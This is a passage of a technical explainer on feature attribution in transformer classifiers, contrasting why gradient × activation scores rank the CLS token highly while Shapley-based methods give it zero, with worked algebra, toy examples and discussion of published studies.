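# Why gradient saliency favours the CLS token in transformer classifiers, and why Shapley attributions do not

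## The classification token and the two kinds of importance score

Feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a number for how much that part mattered to the output. For a text classifier, the parts are tokens, which include words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, and a few special tokens that the software adds. Many classifiers built on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, put a special token called CLS (for "classification") at the front of the input and compute the predicted class from that token's final vector. Scores that multiply a gradient by an activation often rank CLS above every word in the sentence, while Shapley scores, which come from game theory, usually give it a score of zero.

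Suppose a sentiment classifier labels "The acting is superb" positive, with a class score of 4.0. A chart of gradient × activation at a deep layer might show a bar of 2.1 for CLS, 0.9 for "superb", 0.3 for "acting" and almost nothing for the other tokens. A chart from SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley scores, might show 2.6 for "superb", 0.6 for "acting", 0.2 for "The", 0.1 for "is" and no bar for CLS. These numbers are made up for illustration.

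Published comparisons of attribution methods can omit the CLS token. In *ferret*, a software library for comparing these methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran several of them on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", to which their model gave a 92% probability of being positive. SHAP scored each "great" at 0.35 and "nap" at zero. Gradient × input scored "nap" at 0.11, the highest value in the sentence, and the first "Great" at −0.11. The methods therefore disagree about ordinary words too, but the table does not include CLS. The method in *Grad-SAM* (2022) excludes the token deliberately. Although the classifier it explains predicts the class from the final CLS vector, the method sets the CLS score to minus infinity, on the ground that special tokens "cannot provide for good explanations".

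### From the sentence to the class score

A tokenizer first splits the text and adds the special tokens. For BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, the example becomes six tokens: CLS, "the", "acting", "is", "superb" and a closing separator, SEP. The model looks up each token in a table of learned vectors and adds a learned vector for its position (BERT also adds one that marks which of two sentences the token belongs to). The result is the token's input embedding $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d = 768$ in the smaller of the two original versions of BERT. CLS always has the same entry in the table and the same first position, so its input embedding is identical for every example.

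That changes as soon as the first layer has run. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts at $h_i^0 = x_i$ and to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. In each attention head, position $i$ distributes a set of weights over all positions $j$:

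$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are learned linear projections of the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$, each with $d_k$ entries. The weights are positive and sum to one over $j$. The head returns $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ (the value) is a third learned projection, of the vector at position $j$. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads, projects them back to $d$ entries and adds the result to the stream. The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After one layer, the vector at the CLS position contains a mixture of values from "acting", "superb" and the other tokens, and later layers can add more.

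Transformers also need a step that keeps these vectors at a workable size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h) + \epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero, so doubling every entry of $h$ barely changes the result. A learned scale and shift usually follow. BERT applies LayerNorm after each addition to the stream, which rescales the running vector itself. The Vision Transformer instead applies it to a copy of the vector before each attention or feed-forward step.

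Last comes the readout. With $L$ layers and a readout from CLS alone, the logit of class $c$, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is

$$y_c = w_c^\top h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L + b_c$$

where $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned weights (BERT passes the vector through one more small layer first). Other classifiers average the final vectors of all tokens, or take the last token's vector, and a special token at the front does not settle which design is in use. Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024), in *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, put a start token before the text strings that encode their molecules, but neither of their two classifiers reads from it alone. One of them takes the maximum over all positions.

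A classifier needs one vector of fixed length from inputs of any length, and the CLS token provides a position for it. The vectors at word positions already have another use, since BERT's pretraining consists largely of predicting hidden words from their context, and each prediction is made from the final vector at that word's position. CLS stands for no word, so training can use its position to represent the text as a whole. In pretraining, BERT uses the CLS position to predict whether the second of two sentences really followed the first. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) points out that CLS and SEP are also present in every input and are never masked in pretraining.

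The Vision Transformer adapted the CLS token to images. It cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and puts a learned CLS vector in front. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes the final CLS vector in both models as an aggregated summary of the sequence.

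### Scores from gradients

The gradient of the logit with respect to a token's embedding is a vector of $d$ numbers,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}$$

and each entry is the rate at which $y_c$ would change if the matching entry of $x_i$ moved a little. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all tokens at once, which is a large part of the appeal. Gradient saliency is the length of this vector, $\lVert g_i \rVert_2$. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) uses exactly this score for a sentiment classifier, starting from the logit of the correct class.

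Gradient × input multiplies the gradient, entry by entry, by the embedding itself, giving the vector $x_i \odot g_i$. In a linear model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with scalar inputs, the gradient for the first input is $w_1$ whatever the value of $x_1$, while the product $w_1x_1$ is the amount that input adds to the output, which is zero when $x_1$ is zero. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) separates sensitivity, which gradients measure, from saliency, the marginal effect of an input on the prediction, and classifies gradient × input as a measure of saliency. In a deep network, this interpretation is only a local approximation, because the gradients that take the place of the fixed weights describe the model only near a particular input.

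A chart needs one number per token, and there are two common ways to get it. The signed score adds up the entries:

$$s_i = x_i^\top g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

The norm score instead uses the length of the product vector, $n_i = \lVert x_i \odot g_i \rVert_2$. This can reverse a ranking, because large entries of opposite sign cancel in the signed score but all increase the norm. For example, if one token has the products $(3, -3, 0.1)$ and another has $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, their signed scores are 0.1 and 1.5, so the second token ranks first. Their norm scores are about 4.2 and 0.9, which puts the first token ahead.

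Researchers call both scores gradient × input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) defines a token's gradient × input as the signed sum. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) also uses the sum, expressly to keep the direction of each token's influence. *GlobEnc* (2022) and *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) use the norm. A claim that gradient × input ranks CLS first therefore needs to specify which score it refers to.

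Gradient × activation is the same product taken inside the network. In its signed form, at layer $\ell$,

$$s_i^\ell = (h_i^\ell)^\top \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i^\ell}$$

and at $\ell = 0$ it is simply gradient × input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) gives the general definition, the entry-by-entry product of a layer's activations with the gradients of the output with respect to them. Some methods add the products up over layers. Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, do this and can also weight each product by attention.

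The choice of layer matters more for CLS than for any other token. At the input, $h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^0$ is the fixed embedding. In higher layers, the CLS score is for a vector that has absorbed information from the sentence. Its share of the total score tends to grow with depth because the classifier reads only CLS, so the other tokens' outputs in the last block receive no gradient, as *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* notes for a Vision Transformer.

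### Scores from withholding tokens

The other family changes the input and watches the output. Occlusion is the simplest member. It replaces one token with a neutral one, often the mask token from pretraining, and records the drop:

$$A_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\mathrm{mask}_i})$$

The function $f_c$ can be either the logit or the probability of the class. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues use the probability and occlude only the tokens between the special markers.

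Occlusion can mislead when one word changes the effect of another. Suppose the text is "not good" and the logit for "positive" is 0 with both words withheld, 2 with "good" alone, −0.5 with "not" alone and −1.5 with both present. Occluding "good" moves the logit from −1.5 to −0.5, so "good" scores −1. Occluding "not" moves it to 2, so "not" scores −3.5. The scores sum to −4.5, three times the output they are supposed to explain, because each includes the whole effect of combining the words.

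Lloyd Shapley's solution, from the early 1950s, was to a problem about dividing the gains of a joint enterprise among its members. In the version for classifiers the tokens are the players, and a coalition $S$ is a set of tokens that are present while the rest are withheld. The value of the coalition, $v(S)$, is the model's output on that partial input minus the base value, which is the output with every player withheld. With $N$ players in the set $\mathcal{N}$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

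$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the players can join one at a time. Player $i$'s Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins. "Not good" has two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 2, and "not" then adds −3.5. If "not" comes first, it adds −0.5, and "good" then adds −1. The averages are 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", which sum to the output, −1.5.

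Four properties single this formula out, and no other way of dividing the output has all of them:

- Efficiency: the scores of all players add up to the value of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a player that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a weighted sum of two models' outputs, each player's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in the two models.

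All four apply only to players. A token that the analyst never removes is not a player, so it has no Shapley value. Eggen and colleagues, for example, do not treat CLS and the other special tokens as players in their Shapley method.

The exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^N$ coalitions, more than a billion for 30 tokens, so software works from a sample. The standard procedure in SHAP fits an additive model to the outputs on the sampled coalitions, with a base value plus one number for each token present. It weights the coalitions so that the fitted numbers approximate Shapley values. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues limited the sample to 1,000 perturbed copies of each medical abstract. The analyst must also decide how to represent a withheld token in the input. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, replaced it with the vocabulary's token for unknown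 words, but other choices can give different scores.

Efficiency is one form of what Ali and colleagues call conservation, the more general requirement that the input scores sum to the network's output. Shapley values sum to the output minus the base value, and Zafar and colleagues list the base value as an extra score so that the total equals the output. Occlusion lacks this property, as the "not good" example shows. Signed gradient × input has it in a linear model without a constant term, but its definition does not guarantee it in other models.

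### Where the two families meet

It would be tidy to call one family "gradient-based" and the other "game-theoretic", and many surveys do sort methods in roughly this way. Integrated gradients spoils the division. Its designers wanted to repair a fault called saturation. Take the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The output has risen from 0 to 1 on account of $x$, but it is flat at 2, so the gradient is zero and gradient × input is zero as well. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, the reference value that stands for absence, to the actual input:

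$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, integrated gradients summed over all entries of all tokens equal $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. For text, the baseline is typically the embedding of a padding, mask or unknown-word token. A token whose embedding equals its baseline scores zero.

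The same formula follows from game theory. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each negligibly small. In this setting, every input coordinate is divided into tiny pieces, and the pieces of all coordinates join the coalition in random order. When a fraction $\alpha$ of the pieces has joined, the randomness has averaged out and the coalition contains a fraction $\alpha$ of every coordinate. The partial input is then $\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})$, a point on the straight line from $\bar{x}$ to $x$. The next piece changes the output by its own size times the partial derivative at that point. Summing these changes over all the pieces of one coordinate, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$, gives that coordinate's integrated gradient. Integrated gradients is therefore the Aumann–Shapley value of a continuous game in which the players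 are tiny pieces of the embedding.

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, gradient × input and occlusion each assign 1 to both inputs, for a total of 2 against an output of 1. The Shapley value and integrated gradients each assign one half to both inputs. These two methods can differ, though. For $x_1^2x_2$, the Shapley value is still one half for each input, since it depends only on the function's outputs when each input is fully present or fully absent, while integrated gradients assigns two thirds to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$.

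For CLS, whether a method uses gradients matters less than whether it compares the input with a version that has something missing. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all make this comparison, so each needs a definition of absence for a token that is always present. Gradient saliency, gradient × input and gradient × activation need no such definition because they measure the network's local behaviour around a single input.

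### Four views of the disagreement

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about which chart of "The acting is superb" is right, if either is. There are four main positions:

1. The high score is correct, because the classifier takes its answer from the CLS vector and the gradient shows where that answer sits.
2. The high score is an artefact, because attention and LayerNorm distort the product of gradient and activation on its way back through the network.
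3. The zero is correct, because a token that is the same in every input cannot explain why one sentence comes out positive and another negative.
4. The charts do not conflict, because gradient × activation concerns the vectors inside the network during one run, while a Shapley value concerns the effect of supplying or withholding parts of the input.

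## First view: the score shows where the classifier reads its answer

The first view is that the CLS token's high gradient saliency shows where the classifier reads its answer. At the end of the network, this follows from the algebra of the readout, but nearer the input it has to be tested empirically, and few measurements exist.

### The last layer

The linear readout, $y_c = w_c^\top h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L + b_c$, discards the final vector of every token except CLS, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, points out. Changing the final vector of "superb" therefore cannot change the logit:

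$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j^L} = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq \mathrm{CLS}, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L} = w_c$$

These zeros are exact, so gradient saliency, the signed score and the norm score all give every word nothing at this layer. The signed score of CLS is

$$s_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L = (h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L)^\top w_c = y_c - b_c$$

which is the whole logit apart from the constant. If "The acting is superb" has a logit of 4.0 and the bias is 0.1, CLS scores 3.9. The equality holds for the vector that the head actually multiplies. Vision Transformers normalise once more before the head, so there it holds for the normalised vector (LayerNorm changes the signed score of the vector that goes into it, which is a matter for the second view).

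In BERT, the CLS score differs from the logit minus the bias for another reason. BERT's pooler, the small extra layer before the classifier, multiplies the CLS vector by a matrix and passes each entry through the function tanh, which flattens out towards 1 for large inputs. If an entry is 1.5 after the multiplication and its classifier weight is 4, then, ignoring the pooler's bias, it adds $4 \times \tanh(1.5) \approx 3.6$ to the logit. But the slope of tanh at 1.5 is only about 0.18, so the signed score is $4 \times 1.5 \times 0.18 \approx 1.1$. The other tokens still score zero, because the pooler takes only the CLS vector as input. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, also used a head with a tanh layer, a design taken from the text model.

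A chart that ranks tokens by signed score places CLS below all the words for any class whose logit minus the bias is negative, because CLS then has a negative score and the words score zero. Only a ranking by absolute value or by norm puts CLS first for every class.

The same zeros affect training. The training loss reaches the network through the logits alone, so it sends no signal back to the last-layer outputs of the other tokens, and Cheng (2025) accordingly describes them as untrained in the Vision Transformer. (The weights that produce them do learn, since the CLS position uses the same weights.)

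This result reveals little about a trained model, because the zeros hold for any sentence and any weights. A classifier with random weights would produce the same one-bar chart. At the last layer, the chart shows where the programmer attached the head, which anyone can find in the code. The first view is informative about a trained model only if it also holds at earlier layers, where the words can have nonzero scores too.

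### One layer back

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) sets out what the output can depend on at this point: the vector that the token in the readout position brings from the previous layer, and the attention output at that position. For one attention head, leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network, the last layer computes

$$h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L = h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{L-1} + \sum_j a_j\, M h_j^{L-1}$$

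Here $a_j$ is the attention weight that CLS places on token $j$, and the matrix $M$ combines the head's value projection with the output projection that follows it. Hold the attention weights fixed for the moment. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{L-1}} = w_c + a_{\mathrm{CLS}}\,M^\top w_c, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j^{L-1}} = a_j\,M^\top w_c$$

The residual connection carries the CLS vector directly to the output with a weight of exactly 1, while a word reaches the output only through attention, with a fractional weight. Putting the feed-forward network back would replace $w_c$ with a different vector, but that vector would be the same in both expressions.

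Suppose the input has 100 tokens, including CLS, that CLS attends to each with a weight of 0.01, and that $M$ leaves vectors unchanged. The gradient for CLS is $1.01\,w_c$ and the gradient for any other token is $0.01\,w_c$, a ratio of 101 to 1. If $w_c^\top h_j^{L-1} = 1$ for every token, so that all the vectors point equally strongly in the direction of the class, the logit (without its bias) is 2.00. CLS scores 1.01 and the other 99 tokens score 0.01 each, for a total of 0.99. The other tokens therefore account for nearly half of the logit, though each one's score is too small to see on a chart.

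With $N$ tokens and uniform attention, the ratio is $N+1$. It would be 7 for the six-token example sentence and 198 for a Vision Transformer with 196 patches and a CLS token. Lengthening a review would raise the lead of CLS over each word even if the extra words were irrelevant to the classification, which makes the height of the bar hard to interpret as an amount of evidence.

Uneven attention narrows the gap, but as long as $M$ leaves vectors unchanged no word can have a larger gradient than CLS, because no attention weight exceeds 1. The value vectors can change that. Let $M$ multiply everything in the direction of the class by a factor $g$. A word's gradient then overtakes that of CLS when

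$$(a_j - a_{\mathrm{CLS}})\,g > 1$$

Suppose $g = 3$, and CLS attends to a word with weight 0.5 and to itself with weight 0.1. The word then gets $1.5\,w_c$ and CLS gets $1.3\,w_c$. If $g$ is negative, the attention term for CLS has the opposite sign to its direct-path term.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, reports that BERT's heavy attention to special tokens shrinks when researchers account for the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so these tokens pass on little information through attention. This suggests that the term $a_{\mathrm{CLS}}M$ is often small and that the lead of CLS one layer back rests mainly on the residual path. Consistent with this, Qiang and colleagues cite a finding that information in BERT flows through the residual connections about three times as often as through the attention heads.

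The attention weights also depend on the vectors, which opens another route to the output. Write $u_j = w_c^\top M h_j^{L-1}$ for what token $j$ would add to the logit at full attention, $\bar u = \sum_j a_j u_j$ for the attention-weighted average, and $r_j = q_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ for the raw match between the CLS query and the key of token $j$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial r_j} = a_j\,(u_j - \bar u)$$

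Raising a token's match with the query increases the output for the class if the token adds more than the average to that output. If we ignore bias terms in the projections, the key of token $j$ adds $a_j(u_j - \bar u)\,r_j$ to that token's signed score. The query adds the sum of these amounts over all tokens to the score of CLS.

In the 100-token example, let "superb" have $u_j = 10$ while every other token, CLS included, has $u_j = 0$, and let all the matches equal 2, which keeps attention uniform. "Superb" gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 through its value vector and 0.01 × (10 − 0.1) × 2 ≈ 0.2 through its key, for a total of about 0.3. The query terms cancel, so CLS keeps its direct contribution of 1, less 0.002 through its own key. The ratio falls from 101 to a little over 3. A trained classifier that attends more to the words that matter could lower it further, so the residual path makes CLS likely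 to have the highest saliency but doesn't guarantee it.

### Further back

Two layers from the end, a word has more routes to the readout. Its information can move to CLS in either of the last two layers, or move first to another word and then to CLS. These routes multiply quickly with each layer back. In the simplified network with $N = 100$ tokens, uniform attention and unchanged values, averaging an average changes nothing, so the weights $k$ layers back are $1 + (2^k - 1)/N$ for CLS and $(2^k - 1)/N$ for any other token.

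| Layers back from the end | Weight on CLS | Weight on each other token | Ratio | CLS share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | 100% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 101 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 34 | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.07 | 15 | 13.4% |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| 12 | 41.95 | 40.95 | 1.02 | 1.0% |

In a 12-layer network, the depth of the smaller BERT, the same mechanism gives CLS half of the total score one layer from the end, but at the input embeddings CLS scores only 2% higher than each other token. This result is sensitive to the balance between attention and the residual connection. If attention carried one third as much as the residual connection, CLS would still score about 4.3 times as high as each other token at the input, though it would have only 4% of the total. No trained transformer attends uniformly, so these numbers don't predict the scores in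 a particular model. They do show that the argument that CLS scores highly because the classifier reads from it weakens with every layer between the scored tokens and the output.

The meaning of the bar also changes with depth. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023), which computes such scores layer by layer, points out that a layer's score includes only what the network does after that layer, and that scores correspond directly to input tokens only at layer 0. By the 11th layer of BERT, "superb" may account for much of what the CLS vector holds. A defender of the first view can accept this, because the view is about where the answer is at that depth, and tracing it back to words is a separate task.

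### Scores that add up the layers

Methods that sum gradient × activation over the layers include the last-layer result in their total. Qiang and colleagues call the product at a single layer Class Activation Tokens, or CAT. AttCAT multiplies this by the token's attention weights, averages over the heads and adds up the results for layers 1 to $L$. Qiang and colleagues motivate CAT with a linear model in which the logit is a sum over the final vectors of all tokens, each with its own coefficients. When the classifier reads only CLS, every term in that sum except the CLS term is zero, and multiplying by attention weights leaves those terms at zero.

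The simplified network gives an idea of the effect on the total. If we scale each layer's scores to add up to 1 and sum them over the outputs of all 12 layers, CLS gets about 2.10 of the total of 12 and every other token gets about 0.10, a ratio of 21 to 1. The ratio at the input embeddings was 1.02. Nearly all of CLS's lead comes from the last few layers.

This is an inference from the formulas, and the AttCAT paper does not test it. Its experiments, on BERT and two related models, check whether deleting or masking the top-scoring words changes the prediction. The dominance of CLS does little harm in these tests, because the last layer adds zero to every word's score and so does not change the words' order. A user who drops CLS from the chart still has a ranking that comes from the earlier layers.

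Another problem with adding up layers is that they may not be on a common scale. *LeGrad* (2024), which proposes an explanation method for Vision Transformers, applied its way of combining layers to a gradient × activation method and obtained only a slight improvement. It attributes this to the different ranges of activation values in different layers, and uses gradients alone to avoid the problem.

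### Grad-CAM on Vision Transformers

The zeros at the last layer matter in practice for images because a heatmap needs scores for the patches. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, in 2017 for convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of features. It averages the gradient of the class score over all grid positions to get one weight per feature, then takes the weighted sum of the features at each position and sets negative results to zero. To use it on a Vision Transformer, the analyst removes the CLS token and rearranges the 196 patch vectors into a 14 by 14 grid.

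This fails completely at the output of the last layer, where all the patch gradients are zero, so the average is zero and the map is blank. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues say in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* that the reliance on CLS limits methods of this family, which need a final pooling step over positions.

Analysts get around this in two ways. One is to compute the map at an earlier point, usually the normalised vectors that enter an attention step, where patches still have some influence on the output. The other is to apply the feature weights from the CLS gradient to the patch vectors. With a linear head, the CLS gradient at the last layer is $w_c$, so the second method's map shows $w_c^\top h_i^L$ for each patch, which is the score the classifier would give the patch vector if it read that vector. Because the classifier never reads it, the map is nonzero again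 but no longer measures what the logit depends on.

*LeGrad* tests Grad-CAM with and without CLS in the gradient computation, on a model that compares an image with a text query. Including CLS gave marginally better results. The paper also describes including it as the more sensible choice, since the model uses CLS for the comparison.

Researchers seldom say which of these things they did. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, screened about 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close variant to an image transformer. Of these, 101 cited only the original method or others designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing on the method. Another 18 mentioned a suitable adaptation without stating that they used it. The remaining 26 (15%) justified their procedure or explicitly cited earlier work on transformers.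 Wall, Wang and colleagues identified 13 distinct adaptations among them, but in some it was still unclear whether CLS had been removed or used to select the attention weights.

The choice can change the map. For one photograph of a terrier and one standard Vision Transformer, Wall and colleagues computed maps at six points in every layer, with weights from the CLS gradient and from the average patch gradient. Some maps highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and the last-layer maps could be nearly blank. They count well over 100 different maps that a single model allows under options they consider plausible. The audit covers only two conference archives and one journal, and the terrier is an example, not a benchmark. Still, the audit helps explain why the literature on images contains so little about the size of the CLS score. Of the 175 papers, 135 use the method only to make pictures,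 and CLS has no place in the grid of image patches.

The class-discriminative attention map, or CDAM, is closer to the score in dispute. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, stop the gradient at the tokens that enter the last attention layer and compute

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of token $i$ and $f_c$ is the logit. This is signed gradient × activation one attention step back from the readout. Brocki and colleagues found that gradients with respect to the layer-normalised tokens worked far better than gradients with respect to the tokens before normalisation.

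A Vision Transformer normalises only the copy that goes to attention, so a gradient with respect to that copy leaves out the direct path. In the 100-token example, CLS loses its weight of 1 and keeps 0.01, the same as every patch, plus whatever its query contributes. Moving the measurement by one operation within the same block therefore removes almost all of CLS's 101-to-1 lead.

The first view can easily explain this, because the two measurements are taken at different points in the network, and one of those points misses the connection that carries most of the signal. But a reader who sees only a chart labelled "gradient × activation, last block" cannot tell which point was used. The common library for Grad-CAM, pytorch-grad-cam, also works from the normalised copy.

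### Classifiers with a different readout

If the CLS score is high because the head reads CLS, the score should fall when the head reads something else. This is the first view's most useful prediction because it can be tested without changing the CLS token itself.

If the readout averages the final vectors of all $N$ tokens, each vector has the gradient $w_c/N$, and the scores differ only through the vectors. CLS has no advantage in this readout, even if the average includes it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that a Vision Transformer with average pooling over the patches classifies about as well as one with a class token. A first attempt with pooling performed very poorly, but the whole difference came from the learning rate. Two models of similar accuracy can thus have completely different last-layer charts.

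Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, come nearest to this experiment for text. They took the vectors from each layer of a pre-trained BERT, averaged them over the sentence, and trained a small classifier on the average to predict some property of the sentence. Their score for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

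$$\frac{\partial y_c^\ell}{\partial h_{\mathrm{Avg}}^\ell} \cdot h_i^\ell$$

where $y_c^\ell$ is the probability of the correct label. The gradient is the same for every token in the average, so the ranking depends entirely on what each vector contains.

The top-scoring tokens varied with the task. For sentence length, the separator SEP and the full stop scored highest, at least in the higher layers. For the tense of the main verb, endings such as "-ed" and "-s" scored highest. In sentences where two neighbouring words had been swapped, the scores of those two words rose the most. Plots of the vectors confirmed part of this. In the higher layers, the vectors of SEP and the full stop still varied systematically with their position in the sentence, while those of "the" and "and" did not.

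These results support the idea that gradient × activation can identify the vectors from which a readout gets its information. They also show that a special token can score highly because of its content alone, without a dedicated connection to the head. However, the study is of limited use as a control for CLS. Mohebbi and colleagues left CLS out of the average after finding that the average did as well as CLS or better in most layers, so CLS had no path to this classifier and could not score at all. A proper control would include CLS in the average and check whether its score drops to the level of an ordinary token.

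In classifiers built on decoder models, the type behind chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can access the full text. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for medical notes that has no dedicated classification token and applies a linear head to the last token's final vector. The paper does not measure saliency, but the same algebra applies. At the last layer, the final token's attribution is the logit minus the bias, and every earlier token's is zero. One layer back, the final token has the residual path. A CLS token at the start of the input would get zero at the last layer, and it could not collect information about the sentence because no words come before it.

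Some image classifiers separate the position of CLS from its role in the readout. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) proposes a network whose early layers process only patches. The class token joins for the last stage, where each layer updates the class vector from the patch vectors, which stay frozen. The head reads CLS as usual, and CLS has its residual path within that stage. A chart at the input embeddings cannot include CLS because the token has not been added yet, and all the network's information about the image comes from the patches. The network was not designed to test attribution methods, but it shows that CLS can have a high score near the readout even when it has no score at the input.

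### How much of the score CLS has at the input

Most comparisons with Shapley values use input embeddings, since those belong to actual tokens, but the argument from the readout is weakest there. Published layer-by-layer measurements of the CLS share of a class score are hard to find, and there seem to be none for the input embeddings of a fine-tuned text classifier.

The nearest thing is a study of BERT from 2019. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked how much of each input token survives in the vectors deeper in the network. Their method, hidden token attribution, differentiates the vector $e_j^\ell$ at position $j$ and layer $\ell$ with respect to each input embedding $x_i$ and compares the sizes of the results:

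$$c_{i,j}^\ell = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_j^\ell/\partial x_i \right\rVert_2}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial e_j^\ell/\partial x_k \right\rVert_2}$$

They ran the pre-trained model on 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens. A token's own embedding accounted for a median of 30.6% of the sensitivity of the vector at its position after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. An equal split over 58 tokens would give 1.7%, so the residual path preserves far more of the original token than uniform mixing would. But after the last layer, nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity was to other tokens, and at 30% of positions some other token had the largest share.

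After layer 1, CLS's own embedding kept a median share of over 40%, while most other token types were below 35%. This share dropped sharply at layer 4, as it did for SEP. It was replaced mainly by contributions from the words around the boundary between the two sentences, which fits how BERT's pretraining uses CLS.

These shares bear on the class score because, with a linear head, the gradient at an input embedding is

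$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} = \left(\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^L}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} w_c$$

and the matrix in brackets is the one whose size Brunner and colleagues measured for the CLS position. The size of the matrix does not determine the result, though. An embedding may strongly affect the final CLS vector in directions that $w_c$ ignores. Gradient × input then multiplies by the embedding, which can shrink the score or change its sign. The study also used BERT before fine-tuning. When the same researchers looked at two fine-tuned versions for another purpose, they found that fine-tuning had changed the last layers more than the earlier ones.

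The CLS input embedding can also influence the output through the words, which the residual argument misses. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, attention heads in BERT's early layers attend heavily to CLS, so the words can carry information from its embedding. How much this adds is uncertain. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a sequence is longer than the size of a head's value vectors (64 entries in BERT), many different sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output. When they removed the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, the attention to CLS and SEP in one example passage vanished.

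The first view is proven at the last layer, and there is a good argument for it in the residual stream a layer or two earlier. For gradient × input at the embeddings, it is a conjecture. Settling it would require computing signed and norm scores at every layer of a fine-tuned classifier and reporting the scores for CLS along with those for the other tokens.

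## Second view: the score is distorted by attention and LayerNorm

The calculations for the first view left out LayerNorm and assumed that each score fairly measures what a vector contributes. Ali and colleagues argue that gradient × input does not do this in a transformer, because attention heads and LayerNorm both change the total score as it passes back through them. If they are right, the CLS score depends partly on these two components as well as on what the CLS vector holds.

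Their standard is conservation, which they apply to each component separately. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that distributes the output backward, layer by layer, as "relevance". The total relevance a component passes to its inputs must equal the total it received. Signed gradient × activation can be checked against this standard because it gives signed scores to both the inputs and outputs of a component, so their totals can be compared. For a linear layer without a bias, the totals are equal.

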